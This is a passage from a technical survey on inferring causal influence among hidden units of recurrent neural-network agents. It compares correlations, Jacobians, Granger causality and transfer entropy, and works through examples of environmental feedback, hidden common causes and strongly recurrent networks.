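Multiplying the weights by the average slope gives the average sensitivities, so this result relates covariances to gradients even in strongly nonlinear networks. The averaging is essential because the effect of a small push on a single run of a chaotic network grows exponentially, which would make a product of Jacobians from one run a poor guide to the covariances.

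The result may not apply to a trained agent. Clark notes that correlated weights or low-rank structure, meaning weights that act through only a few directions, would invalidate the derivation. Training can create both when it adjusts many weights together for the same task. The proof also assumes that any outside input is independent across units, but an agent's observation usually reaches many units at once. The error bound is an average over pairs, so it allows large errors for a few strongly coupled pairs, which may be the ones in a control loop.

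The formula may still work for some networks that the proof doesn't cover. Clark cites simulations by Shen and Hu, who first proposed the formula. In these, a similar formula held for networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units and for networks with partly symmetric weights. The only way to find out whether the formula holds for a trained agent is to compute both sides. Even where it holds, same-time covariances alone don't determine the couplings, just as they don't in any linear network.

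### The environment inside the regression

When an agent acts, its observations depend on its hidden state. Suppose that the environment responds immediately:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B o(t)

o(t) = K h(t) + e(t)

B is the sensitivity of the hidden state to the observation, K describes how the environment turns the hidden state into an observation by way of the action, and e(t) is an outside disturbance that is independent over time. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

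h(t+1) = (A + BK) h(t) + B e(t)

This has the same form as the original linear network, with A + BK in place of A. The lagged regression therefore gives A + BK, while the Jacobian of the update rule is A. For example, with a single component and A = 0.9, B = 1 and K = −0.6, the regression gives 0.3 and the Jacobian is 0.9.

Both numbers are correct. If the researcher pushes h while replaying recorded observations, 90% of the push remains after one step and 59% after five. If the agent runs freely, 30% remains after one step and 0.2% after five. The one-step difference, 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, is BK, the environment's contribution.

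Control engineers know this equation well. *Non-Asymptotic State-Space Identification of Closed-Loop Stochastic Linear Systems using Instrumental Variables* (Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2023) uses it for "indirect identification", in which an engineer estimates the combined matrix from data and then uses the known feedback rule to solve for A and B. A researcher with the agent's weights already knows A and B exactly, and can instead find the effect of the environment by subtracting A from the regression result.

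Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, give an example in which feedback hides an instability. One component would grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step if left alone, but a controller subtracts the component's current value each time, so the recorded values halve from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5. Proctor and colleagues recovered the growth factor, A, from the recorded inputs and the input's known effect on the state, B. They needed to know B because the input was always exactly minus the state, so any A and B with A − B = 0.5 would fit the data. Independent variation in the observations, such as e(t), removes this ambiguity.

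In a similar case, neuroscientists have disagreed about why activity in the motor cortex rotates during reaching movements, in the sense that a linear model fitted to it turns the state around in a plane. Many took this as a sign of connections within the motor cortex. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained artificial networks to hold a simulated arm in place against sudden loads, using sensory signals that arrived 50 milliseconds late. The activity rotated even in networks trained with all recurrent connections set to zero, where the rotation had to come from the loop through the arm. They also found rotations in monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the limbs.

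The fitted rotation is therefore not evidence of recurrent dynamics in the monkeys' motor cortex, though the cortex may still have them. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* found a similar ambiguity in another brain area. Models in which context changed the inputs and models in which it changed the recurrent dynamics both explained the recordings. The two kinds of model predict different responses to perturbations, so an experiment could distinguish them.

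### Persistent disturbances and environments with memory

The gap measures the environment's effect only if the disturbance e(t) is independent over time. If each disturbance is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, the regression in the example gives 0.89 instead of 0.3. This is almost the same as the Jacobian's 0.9, so a researcher could conclude that the environment has no effect, although K is still −0.6.

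The feedback lowers the coefficient and the persistence of the disturbance raises it, so the two errors nearly cancel. Regressing o(t) on h(t) to estimate K directly fails in the same way, giving −0.01. The hidden state contains earlier disturbances, which resemble the present one, so part of the disturbance ends up in the coefficient. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) describes how feedback biases standard methods by correlating a system's input with its noise. According to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), such estimates can remain wrong even with infinite data.

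Engineers often respond by using an instrumental variable, a signal that is related to the input but independent of the noise. With a simulated agent, the researcher can create one through a small intervention, adding small random numbers to the hidden state at each step. Dividing the covariance between these numbers and o(t) by the variance of the numbers gives K = −0.6, however persistent the disturbances are.

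The environment usually has its own memory as well. In the agents considered here, an action affects the next observation and not the current one, so a more realistic version of the example is

h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + o(t)

o(t+1) = −0.6 h(t) + e(t+1)

with e again independent over time. The regression of h on its previous value now gives 0.56, which is neither A nor A + BK. Longer delays are no better. After a push of 1, h is 0.21 higher two steps later, of which 0.81 comes from the internal path and −0.6 from the environment. Squaring the one-step coefficient predicts 0.32, and C(2)C(0)⁻¹ gives −0.09, which has the wrong sign.

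The relation fails because the latest observation, o, also carries information forward, so h alone is no longer the complete state. If the researcher treats h and o together as the state, the regression gives a matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (−0.6, 0), and the square of this matrix contains the correct 0.21. The regression also separates the two paths, since 0.9 is internal and −0.6 is the environment's response.

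An environment with a longer memory requires more variables in the regression. For the sliding-mass agent, the researcher would have to include the velocity of the mass, taken from the simulator. The regression would then estimate the whole joint matrix of Ger and Barak, including the environmental path. Any part of the environment's state that is missing from the record can act as a hidden common cause.

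### Four possible outcomes

The table lists what a researcher can conclude about components A and B from each combination of results. "Correlated" means their same-time correlation exceeds the baseline from mismatched runs. "Sensitive" means the one-step sensitivity of B to A, computed from the update rule and put on a common scale, clearly differs from zero when averaged over the states the agent visits.

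| Result | Explanations that remain possible | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated and sensitive | A drives B; a common cause produces most of the correlation and A adds little; the sensitivity is to a direction that hardly varies in ordinary runs | Compare C(1)C(0)⁻¹ with the average Jacobian in sign and size, including the observation as a predictor |
| Correlated but not sensitive | A common cause; a path through other components that takes several steps; a path through the environment; a saturated unit or closed gate | Multiply Jacobians over more steps; replay observations from independently drawn starting states; try larger pushes |
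| Sensitive but not correlated | Effects that cancel; a direction that hardly varies; an effect that appears only at a lag; a variable that a control loop holds steady | Compute lagged covariances; limit the Jacobian to the visited directions; cut the suspected loop |
| Neither correlated nor sensitive | No influence; an influence whose sign changes with context; an influence that needs a large change, a longer delay or the environment | Split the record by context; push A by small and large amounts in the running agent and follow B for many steps |

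In the three-component example, both x and y and y and z are correlated, but only x and y are sensitive. The common cause x fully explains the correlation between y and z, and the regression confirms this because x was recorded.

A sensitivity without a correlation deserves as much attention as the reverse. In the two-unit loop with couplings of opposite sign, the units have no same-time correlation, yet each strongly affects the other. Researchers who keep only the directions that correlate with a task can also miss causes. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* fits recurrent networks to large recordings of neurons and divides their activity into directions aligned with stimuli, choices and movements, and directions at right angles to these. The activity outside the task-related directions still helped drive the networks'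 decisions, so an analysis that discarded it as noise would have missed part of the cause.

### When both measures omit the same thing

Agreement between correlations and gradients is good evidence if they could have disagreed. In the three-component example, a coding error in the Jacobian or a mistake in centering the data would probably have produced a mismatch, so the match helps rule these out. It doesn't help rule out an influence that is missing from both calculations.

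Both the regression and the Jacobian can easily omit the path through the environment. For the agent with A = 0.9 and K = −0.6, a regression that includes the observation, as it should when checking the update rule, gives a coefficient of 0.9, and so does the Jacobian. Both would still give 0.9 if K were 0 or −0.8. A researcher who concluded that the component holds its value for many steps would be wrong about the running agent, because the environment removes most of any push within a step or two.

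Correlations and gradients also usually come from the same ordinary runs. If a gate opens only after a rare, large disturbance, those runs may not include it opening, and the gradients at the recorded states will be close to zero. Both measures would then wrongly indicate that the gate's input has no effect.

Averaging can hide an influence from both measures too. Auconi and colleagues study a system in which y gradually decays and x drives it through its square:

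dx/dt = −x/10 + noise

dy/dt = 0.5 x² − 0.2 y

Positive and negative values of x are equally likely and have the same effect on y, so the covariance between x and y is zero at every lag. The sensitivity of dy/dt to x equals x, so it also averages to zero. The entries for x's effect on y are therefore zero in both C(t)C(0)⁻¹ and the average gradients, even though y would decay to zero without x.

The average absolute sensitivity would reveal the influence, as would a regression that includes x² as a predictor. *Non-linear correlations underlie linear response and causality* (2024) generalizes this idea by calculating responses from correlations among many nonlinear functions of the state. Its estimates converged in tests as the number of functions and samples increased. Auconi and colleagues instead measure how much a push to x changes the entire predicted distribution of y, relative to how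 far it moves x outside its natural fluctuations. Because this measure cannot be negative, the effects at positive and negative x add up instead of canceling.

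## Granger causality tests and hidden common causes

Granger causality is the usual test of whether one variable's past improves predictions of another. Neuroscientists often use it when they cannot stimulate the cells or regions they study, because it needs only recordings. It is stricter than a lagged correlation because it accounts for what the second variable's own past already predicts. But a good predictor may have only a weak effect, and a researcher who doesn't record a common cause may find an influence that doesn't exist.

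Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, trace the test to two premises of the economist Clive Granger: a cause comes before its effect, and it contains information about the effect that no other variable contains. The second premise refers to all variables, but a test can include only the recorded ones.

### Two regressions and a log ratio

To test whether component A Granger-causes component B, the researcher fits two linear regressions to the same record. The reduced regression predicts B's next value from the past of every recorded variable except A. The full regression also includes A's past. If the errors of the reduced regression have variance Δ₁ and those of the full regression have variance Δ₂, the Granger value is

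ln(Δ₁/Δ₂)

A value of zero means that A's past does not improve the prediction. Adding predictors never worsens the fit to the data used for fitting, so even unrelated components almost always give a value slightly above zero. If the record is long, the model fits well and A's past adds one coefficient, a Granger value is significant at the 5% level when its product with the number of time steps exceeds 3.84. The threshold rises with more coefficients.

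In the earlier two-unit loop, with couplings of 0.5 and −0.5 and noise of variance 1 in each unit, predicting h₁ from its own last value leaves an error variance of 1.5. Adding the last value of h₂ reduces this to 1, the variance of the noise, so the Granger value from h₂ to h₁ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The value from h₁ to h₂ is the same. The test therefore detects influence in both directions, which same-time correlations miss in this loop.

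The Granger values do not show what kind of loop this is, because they have no sign. Swapping the signs of the two couplings would leave both values at 0.41. The signs appear in the coefficients of the full regression, which are the same coefficients that the fluctuation-response relation gives.

Transfer entropy applies the same idea without assuming that the relation is linear. It measures how much A's past reduces the uncertainty about B's next value:

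H(next B | past of B) − H(next B | past of B and A)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the vertical bar means "given". Both terms can also include the pasts of other recorded variables, as in the Granger test. A Gaussian variable with variance Δ has entropy ½ ln(2πeΔ). In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the difference is therefore ½ ln(Δ₁/Δ₂), which is half the Granger value.

Outside such systems, transfer entropy can detect influences that a linear regression misses, but it is much harder to estimate because the researcher needs the probability of each next value for every combination of past values. Baldovin and colleagues warn that this may be difficult with more than one or two conditioning variables, and an agent may have hundreds.

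### The same influence with different amounts of noise

Baldovin and colleagues use a resistor to explain the difference between affecting a variable and predicting it. The voltage across the resistor determines the current, which a researcher measures with a noisy meter. Raising the voltage changes the reading by an amount that depends only on the resistor's conductance. But how well the voltage predicts the reading also depends on the meter's noise.

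They then calculate both quantities for a model with two variables:

x₁(t+1) = 0.71 x₁(t) + 0.71 x₂(t) + noise with variance D₁

x₂(t+1) = 0.71 x₂(t) + noise with variance D₂

(The exact weight is √2/2.) Raising x₂ by 1 always raises x₁ by 0.71 one step later, whatever the noise. The Granger value from x₂ to x₁, using one past step, is

ln[(1 + 4r + 2r²)/(1 + 3r)]

where r = D₂/D₁. The full regression has only the noise in x₁ as its error. The reduced regression lacks x₂, so its error also includes whatever x₂ contributes that the last value of x₁ doesn't reveal. This contribution grows as x₂ varies more.

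| Noise ratio r | Response of x₁ to x₂ | Rescaled response | Granger value | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

The Granger value increases more than four-hundredfold even though the influence does not change. The response, rescaled to the common scale described earlier, also depends on the noise, but it levels off at 0.41 while the Granger value continues to grow.

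A Granger value can differ between two situations even when the coupling is the same. If a maze agent's component A varies little in corridors but widely at junctions, its Granger value for B will be higher at junctions even if the weight from A to B is constant. The researcher should compare the regression coefficients, or the sensitivities, before concluding that the agent uses the connection differently.

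### A common cause outside the record

In the earlier three-component network, x drives both y and z, which do not affect each other, and a regression on all three components correctly gives y a weight of zero in the equation for z. If the researcher records only y and z, the best prediction from their last values is

z(t+1) ≈ 0.08 y(t) + 0.58 z(t)

The weight of 0.08 comes from x, not from any effect of y on z. A high value of y is evidence that x was high one step earlier. Since x partly retains its value, it is probably still somewhat high and about to raise z. Because y and z have the same role in the network, z also gets a weight of 0.08 in the regression for y. A researcher could conclude that y and z excite each other in a feedback loop, even though there is no connection between them.

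The Granger value here is only 0.009, but the false link would still pass a significance test. In a record of 1,000 steps, the number of steps times the value is about 8.7, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. Collecting more data would make the false link look even more certain.

A missing common cause can also hide a real influence. If y lowered z with a weight of about −0.084, leaving x out of the one-step regression would add a positive bias that cancels this effect, and the regression would give y a weight of zero.

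Adding more past steps may not solve the problem, although in a system without noise, enough past values of the recorded variables can often stand in for a hidden one. Baldovin and colleagues tried this approach, called embedding, on the version of the network with weak feedback from y to x. They treated the last few values of y and z as the complete state and used the fluctuation-response formula to estimate how z responds to y.

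The estimate was wrong with one past value of each variable, and adding more past values did not improve it and, in their example, made it worse. They stress that the failure is not due to a shortage of data. New noise enters x at every step, and no finite set of past values of y and z contains enough information to reconstruct x exactly.

Including more past steps doesn't remove the false Granger link either. Its value is 0.0087 with one past step and 0.0096 with unlimited past steps. The link remains because y and z are in effect two noisy measurements of x, and two measurements give a better estimate of x than one, no matter how long each record is.

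Sometimes a researcher can record every relevant variable, but not all at once. Zhang and Takahashi (2026) combine recordings that each cover some of the variables in *SPIDER*. Their basic method requires every pair of variables to appear together in at least one recording. An extended version fills in missing pairs by assuming that a few shared sources produce most of the activity. They used it to estimate directed influences among 50 brain areas from 43 sessions, and the strongest matched known anatomical projections well. But this approach can't recover a common cause that is missing from every recording.

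### Stokes and Purdon's objections

Neuroscientists disagree about how to estimate and interpret Granger causality even when there are no hidden causes. Patrick Stokes set out two objections in his doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data* (2015), and published them in a 2017 journal article with his adviser, Patrick Purdon. The objections concern the statistician John Geweke's version of the measure, which can also break the Granger value down by frequency. Neuroscientists use this version to study brain rhythms.

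One objection is that the two regressions may need different numbers of past steps, which forces a trade-off between bias and variance. In the two-unit loop, the full regression needs only one, because the last values of h₁ and h₂ contain all the past information that helps predict the next step. The reduced regression leaves out h₂, so older values of h₁ become useful because they contain traces of it. With one past step, the reduced regression's error variance is 1.5 and the Granger value is 0.41. With unlimited past steps, these fall to 1.31 and 0.27. Using one past step therefore overestimates the Granger value by about half, however long the record is. Using many removes this bias but requires estimating many more coefficients, which makes the result less stable.

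*On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues, 2017) confirmed the problem by repeating one of Stokes and Purdon's simulations 100 times. In the simulation, the first of three nodes drove the second, and the second drove the third. Separate regressions gave strongly biased results with three past steps, the correct number for the full model, and widely varying results with 20. Stokes's thesis reports that separate regressions can even give negative values at some frequencies.

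The remedy is to fit only the full model and calculate the reduced model's error from it mathematically, the kind of calculation that gave the figure of 1.31 above. Faes and colleagues found this method accurate in the same simulation. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) also tested it on 10,000 simulated series of 500 steps each in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*. Its bias and variance were much smaller than those of separate regressions, though the difference shrank for very long series.

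Stokes and Purdon accepted this solution in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017). They regretted missing earlier papers that described it, and corrected their statement that a popular toolbox by Barnett and Seth used separate fits. They noted that many researchers still fit two models. Barnett and colleagues agreed that Stokes and Purdon had identified why separate regressions fail, but added that measurement noise, filtering and coarse sampling can make even the full model hard to fit with a few past steps. An agent's activation record avoids these problems if the researcher saves the exact values at every step.

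The two sides did not agree on the other objection, which is about what the measure means. In a second simulation, one node drives another, and the receiving node has its own natural frequency. Changing that frequency from 10 to 30 or 50 Hz greatly changes the receiver's activity but does not change the Granger value at any frequency. Stokes and Purdon argue that this makes the measure unsuitable for neuroscientists who want to explain the receiver's rhythm.

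The two-variable model shows why the property arises. Suppose x₁ retains a fraction m of its last value instead of 0.71, and both noise variances are 1. Both regressions include the last value of x₁, so both can predict the part that it retains. With unlimited past steps, the Granger value from x₂ to x₁ is 0.53 for every m between −1 and 1, so a researcher can't use it to learn how the total effect changes with m. A push of 1 to x₂ has a total effect on x₁ of 2.7 if m is 0.1, and of 24 if m is 0.9.

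Barnett and colleagues reply that Granger causality measures "directed information flow", the extent to which one variable's past reduces uncertainty about another's future, and is not meant to describe a physical mechanism. They see the regression only as a tool for estimating this quantity, much as a straight line is for estimating a correlation. They recommend that researchers who want a mechanism use methods that compare explicit models of the circuit. These methods need a few well-motivated hypotheses, while Granger causality is better suited to exploration.

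Faes and colleagues also think it is reasonable for the measure to be independent of the receiver. They recover the missing information by combining a closely related measure with the receiver's power at each frequency, which shows how much of that power comes from the other node. But they agree that methods based on lags in recordings do not measure causality in the stronger sense used elsewhere.

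Stokes and Purdon accept that information flow and mechanism are different concepts, but doubt that researchers keep them apart in practice. They also argue that a Granger value depends on the fitted model and is hard to interpret without it, yet many papers do not report the model. Reporting the model is good practice for work on agents too, since its coefficients show the signs of the effects and how the receiver depends on its own past, which the log ratio omits.

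Barnett and colleagues are right that Granger causality measures what it is defined to measure. But a claim that one component of an agent holds another steady is a claim about mechanism, and neither side thinks a Granger value alone can establish a mechanism.

Loops make the interpretation harder still. *When Two Become One* (Chicharro and Ledberg, 2012) shows that when subsystems interact, the contribution of causal connections to the system's natural activity often can't be described as the effect of one subsystem on another. In the two-unit loop, for example, the value of h₁ that affects h₂ already includes earlier effects of h₂ on h₁. A researcher can measure what happens after an outside disturbance to h₁, but this doesn't divide the loop's natural activity into a part due to h₁ and a part due to h₂.

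### Evolved agents with known connections

In simulated agents, researchers can compare these measures with known connections and with the effects of damage. Seth (2005), in *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, studied networks optimized to keep a simulated head and eye pointed at a target. He varied the environment's structure and used Granger causality to map the influences within each network from its activity. Networks that supported rich, adaptive behaviour had more Granger links and a stronger flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs than those that supported simple behaviour.

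A Granger network shows which units help to predict others during a particular behaviour, whereas a wiring diagram shows which units can affect each other directly. A physical connection may be missing from the Granger network because its source unit hardly varied during that behaviour.

Seth found that the analysis could also predict how lesions (damage to parts of the network) would affect its function. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because a lesion is an intervention. It suggests Granger causality can help researchers decide which units to test first. But removing a unit removes all its connections at once, so correctly predicting a lesion's effect doesn't confirm any individual link.

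In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019) report a less favourable result. They evolved small circuits of 16 binary neurons connected by two-input logic gates. One task was to detect the direction of motion from two light sensors, and the other was to locate a sound from its arrival times at two ears. Of 100 evolutionary runs per task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound locator.

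Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested transfer entropy under unusually good conditions. They recorded every neuron, included every possible sensory pattern, and knew that each update depended only on the step before. The neurons also had no noise. They computed the transfer entropy for every pair of neurons and compared it with the influences they had worked out from the gates.

| Result | Motion detection | Sound location |
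|---|---|---|
| Real links found, per circuit | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links, per circuit | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Share of real links found | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Share of unconnected pairs reported as linked | 6.4% | 15.0% |

In these figures, any transfer entropy above zero counts as a link. More than half of the links found in each task were false. The false alarm rates still look low because most pairs of neurons have no connection. A higher threshold would remove some false links, but also some real ones.

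Many of the missed links came from the way gates combine their inputs. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. If both inputs are random, knowing only one does not help predict the output, so the transfer entropy from each input is zero, even though the two together determine the output completely. Measuring each input separately misses less with an and-gate. Its output has 0.81 bits of entropy, and each input alone provides 0.31, which leaves 0.19 bits unaccounted for.

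Some of the false links ran backward, from effect to cause. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami explain that such errors can occur when a periodic signal produces accidental correlations. The same problem may arise with a maze agent that repeats its route, because almost any component whose activity repeats with the route will help to predict the others.

Testing neurons in pairs also ignores the other recorded neurons. If the researcher conditions on one input of the exclusive-or gate, the other input provides a full bit of information about the output, and the missing link appears. Conditioning can also remove links due to recorded common causes. But the number of combinations doubles with every neuron added, so the test soon requires an impractical amount of data.

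The errors therefore show that transfer entropy can fail even when a researcher records everything, if the analysis uses only two variables at a time. The share of false links depended on the task and was larger for the sound locators. The circuits were also very small and used only on-off neurons, so the error rates may not apply to an ordinary recurrent agent.

### Causal emergence and reward

Other measures give a single number for the whole hidden state. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, studied "causal emergence" in agents that learn by trial and error, meaning how much the whole system predicts about its own future beyond what its parts predict separately. They trained agents with and without recurrent memory on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft.

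Pigozzi and Levin recorded 64 internal activations in each agent at regular points in training. They used correlations to compute the mutual information, a symmetric measure of dependence, between activations one step apart. They then split the activations into two groups, averaged each group, and estimated how much the whole predicted beyond the two parts.

Pigozzi and Levin found that measurements from the first 20% of training predicted an agent's final reward. In all six tasks, causal emergence gave better predictions than any one of five standard measures, such as entropy or autocorrelation. Compared with the standard measures combined, causal emergence alone was worse in four tasks, equal in one and better in one. Adding it to the combined measures improved predictions in three tasks and made no significant difference in the other three.

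This supports the claim that early patterns in an agent's activity help predict its eventual performance. Pigozzi and Levin say that their results cannot establish causality or show that causal emergence drives learning. They plan to test this with interventions.

The measure is also weak evidence for internal control, as the agents without memory show. Their activations depend only on the current input, so one step's activations have no internal effect on the next step's. Any relation between steps must come from the environment, either because successive inputs are similar or because the agent's actions affect later inputs. Yet Pigozzi and Levin found no significant difference between agents with and without memory in how well changes in causal emergence aligned with reward. The measure does not separate the internal path from the environmental one, and a single number for the whole state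 can't identify which components might form a loop.

### Recording every hidden unit

A researcher with full access to an agent can avoid most hidden common causes. If the record includes the observation and the complete recurrent state at every step, no hidden common cause in the environment can be mistaken for a direct internal effect. Recording only the hidden units is not enough. In the earlier example with persistent observations, doing so produced a false coefficient.

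A recorded common cause can still create a false link if the regression has the wrong form. Suppose x varies slowly and symmetrically around zero, and two other components both depend on its square:

y(t+1) = x(t)² + noise

z(t+1) = x(t)² + noise

As in the earlier system where x acts through its square, x gets a coefficient of zero in a linear regression for z. The last value of y contains x(t−1)², which resembles x(t)², so y gets a positive coefficient. If x is Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, and the noise has variance 1, y's coefficient is 0.32. The regression therefore misses x's effect on z and makes y look like a cause of z when it isn't. Adding x² as a predictor corrects both errors, but the researcher has to know or discover that it is needed.

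Granger causality also requires each component to have some variation of its own. In the first toy network, h₁ receives the observations and feeds h₂ with a weight of 0.3, and all the variation comes from the observations. With h₁ in the regression, the prediction of h₂ is perfect. If the observations are independent from step to step and the researcher leaves them out, the prediction without h₁ has some error, so the Granger value is infinite. If the researcher includes them, the last two values of h₂ determine h₁(t−1), which together with o(t−1) determines h₁(t). The prediction is then perfect even without h₁, so h₁'s past adds nothing, although h₁ still drives h₂.

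The need for independent variation may also help explain a mixed result in neuroscience. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* (Kispersky and colleagues, 2011) modeled three neurons that inhibited one another in a ring, each with its own noisy input. Granger causality correctly recovered the ring. But according to *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011), the study also found that the mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working when its properties change can make the method fail.

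With an artificial agent, the researcher can supply this variation by adding small independent random numbers to each hidden unit. But that is an intervention, so the researcher could measure the response to the added numbers directly.

The environmental path is harder to test because the environment may have a state that the agent does not observe. Suppose an agent observes only the position of a ball that it cannot touch, and its hidden state contains an estimate of the ball's velocity. The ball's next position depends on its velocity as well as its latest position, so adding the agent's hidden state improves the prediction. A researcher who includes only one past position could wrongly conclude that the hidden state affects the ball. If the ball moves at a constant velocity, including two past positions removes the error.

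But including more past observations can also hide a real influence. Suppose the agent can push the ball, and its hidden state fully determines each push. The hidden state comes from past observations, so a regression with enough of them could predict the push without using the hidden state. The hidden state would then add nothing to the prediction of the ball's motion, even though it affects that motion.

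Researchers can avoid this problem by studying agents that choose their actions partly at random. The random part of each action is independent of the ball's earlier motion and of everything the agent has observed. If the random part helps predict where the ball goes next, the agent's actions affect the ball.

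## Checking the method on circuits whose wiring is known

All the methods described so far can report influences that do not exist and miss real ones. A researcher can measure how often this happens by running the whole analysis on a network with known connections. The test network has to behave like the agent, with similar time scales, correlations and inputs, because the same method can work well on one kind of activity and badly on another.

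### What to count as an error

The true positive rate is the share of real links that a method finds, and precision is the share of reported links that are real. The false positive rate is the share of unconnected pairs that the method reports as linked. This rate can look low when few pairs have a link, as in Tehrani-Saleh and Adami's circuits. If 1% of the ordered pairs in a network of 512 units have a link, there are about 2,600 links and 259,000 unconnected pairs. A method that finds 74% of the links and wrongly reports only 1% of the unconnected pairs will then report about 1,900 real links and 2,600 false ones.

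The researcher also needs to check each claim against the right known answer, which is the Jacobian for a direct effect and the measured response to a perturbation for a total effect.

In the roundworm experiments described earlier, Randi and colleagues found a reliable response in 6% of the neuron pairs they tested. These responses include signals that arrive through other neurons, and the shortest wired path between responding pairs averaged 2.1 connections. Many directly wired pairs passed a statistical test for having no response. A model limited to the wiring matched the measured responses poorly, even after Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to those responses. The measured responses predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than models based on the wiring did. A method that correctly inferred influences from spontaneous activity might therefore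 score badly against the wiring diagram.

Almost every pair of recurrent units in a trained agent has a nonzero weight, so counting links requires a cutoff. Comparing the signs and sizes of the estimates with the true sensitivities is usually more informative.

### False links in strongly recurrent networks

Inferred wiring can still be wrong even if every unit is recorded for an unlimited time. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, tested inference methods on simulated neurons arranged in a ring. Every neuron had the same pattern of weights to the others, with a peak for its near neighbors and a dip farther out. Das and Fiete scaled all the weights by a single number, which changed the strength of the recurrence but not the architecture.

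Researchers compared weak, medium and strong coupling. *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (Medical Xpress, 2020) describes these as the regimes of a sensory circuit, a sensory circuit that amplifies its input, and a memory circuit. With strong coupling, the network produced its own activity patterns, and unconnected neurons became highly correlated. A wide range of methods then falsely detected links between them.

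Das and Fiete trace the errors to a mismatch between the network's real dynamics and the model that the method assumes. An analysis that uses the right model can attribute a correlation to the connections that produced it, but a slightly wrong model leaves some of the correlation unexplained, and the method accounts for the remainder by adding false links.

In a linear ring, stronger coupling increases the error caused by a small mismatch between the sampling interval and the update step. Suppose each unit keeps half of its last value, receives c times the last value of each of its two neighbors, and has its own independent noise. The researcher saves only every second step but analyzes the record as if the steps were consecutive. With unlimited data, the regression gives the square of the true weight matrix. Its weight between neighbors, 2 × 0.5 × c = c, happens to be correct, but it also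 gives units two places apart a weight of c², although they have no direct link.

The false weight is therefore c times as large as the real one. It is easy to dismiss at c = 0.05, but it reaches 24% of the real weight at c = 0.24, just below the value at which the ring becomes unstable.

A researcher studying an agent can avoid this mismatch by saving every step. It is harder to avoid using a linear model for a nonlinear network. Agents that hold information in memory are also likely to be more like the strongly coupled ring than the weakly coupled one.

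As a possible remedy, Das and Fiete propose briefly suppressing the whole network and analyzing its activity just afterward, while it is still far from its usual state. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) points out that this does not require controlling neurons one by one. The remedy probably helps because the recurrent connections have not yet had time to rebuild the correlations. The study's 2019 preprint, *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, also suggests injecting strong noise.

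The equivalent in an agent is to reset the hidden state and analyze the next few steps. As with replayed observations, the resets should use many different states, with the components drawn independently.

### When fast correlations reveal the wiring

*Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026) shows that correlations can recover connections in some strongly nonlinear networks, even if most of the neurons were not recorded. Like Clark's linear equivalence, the result applies to large networks with partly random weights, but it also covers spiking neurons.

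The method uses only the fast part of the correlations. A synapse and the neuron that receives it smooth the signal, so rapid fluctuations pass through them weakly. In a standard model of spiking neurons, signal strength falls with frequency ω as ω^(−3/2) after one link and as ω^(−3) after two. At ten times the frequency, a direct influence is therefore about 32 times weaker, while an influence through one intermediate neuron is 1,000 times weaker. As a result, direct links leave narrow peaks in the lagged correlations, and longer paths leave broader ones.

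At high frequencies, the correlation between neurons i and j is approximately

C_ij = V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

Here V_ij is the effective connection from j to i, which combines the weight, the smoothing and neuron i's responsiveness. C_ii and C_jj describe how each neuron's own activity varies at that frequency, and the star marks the complex conjugate, which reverses time. Signals take time to travel, so each neuron's influence on the other appears only when that neuron leads, which lets the researcher separate the two directions.

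The formula includes only the two neurons. A hidden common cause acts on each of them through one link, so its contribution fades as quickly as that of a two-link path.

Wakhloo and Mizera tested the method on a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, each receiving input from about 100 others. They recorded 150 excitatory and 50 inhibitory neurons for 5.6 hours of simulated time and fitted the correlations at frequencies from 8 to 500 cycles per second. The estimated connection strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.86 for excitatory links and 0.99 for inhibitory links, which were four times stronger on average.

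This is an impressive result for a recording of one neuron in five. However, it took 5.6 hours of data, about a million times the 20 milliseconds over which an input's effect on these neurons' membranes fades. A correlation with the true strengths also doesn't show how many false links a researcher would report after choosing a cutoff.

The result is consistent with Das and Fiete because it depends on conditions that their strongly coupled ring would violate. The network's statistics must be constant over time, and its neurons must not fire in synchrony. External input must fluctuate independently across neurons, except for input that arrives through fixed connections from other neurons. Any activity patterns shared by the whole population must be stable and barely respond to perturbation. Wakhloo and Mizera note that the same network can meet this last condition with some inputs but not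 others, in which case the method applies only to recordings made while the shared patterns are quiet.

### Slow agents with discrete steps

Trained agents probably break several of these conditions. Their units share observations, which also violates Clark's assumptions. The shared patterns are also active in Li and colleagues' maze agents, which navigate using a few directions of the hidden state while that state keeps moving around a loop.

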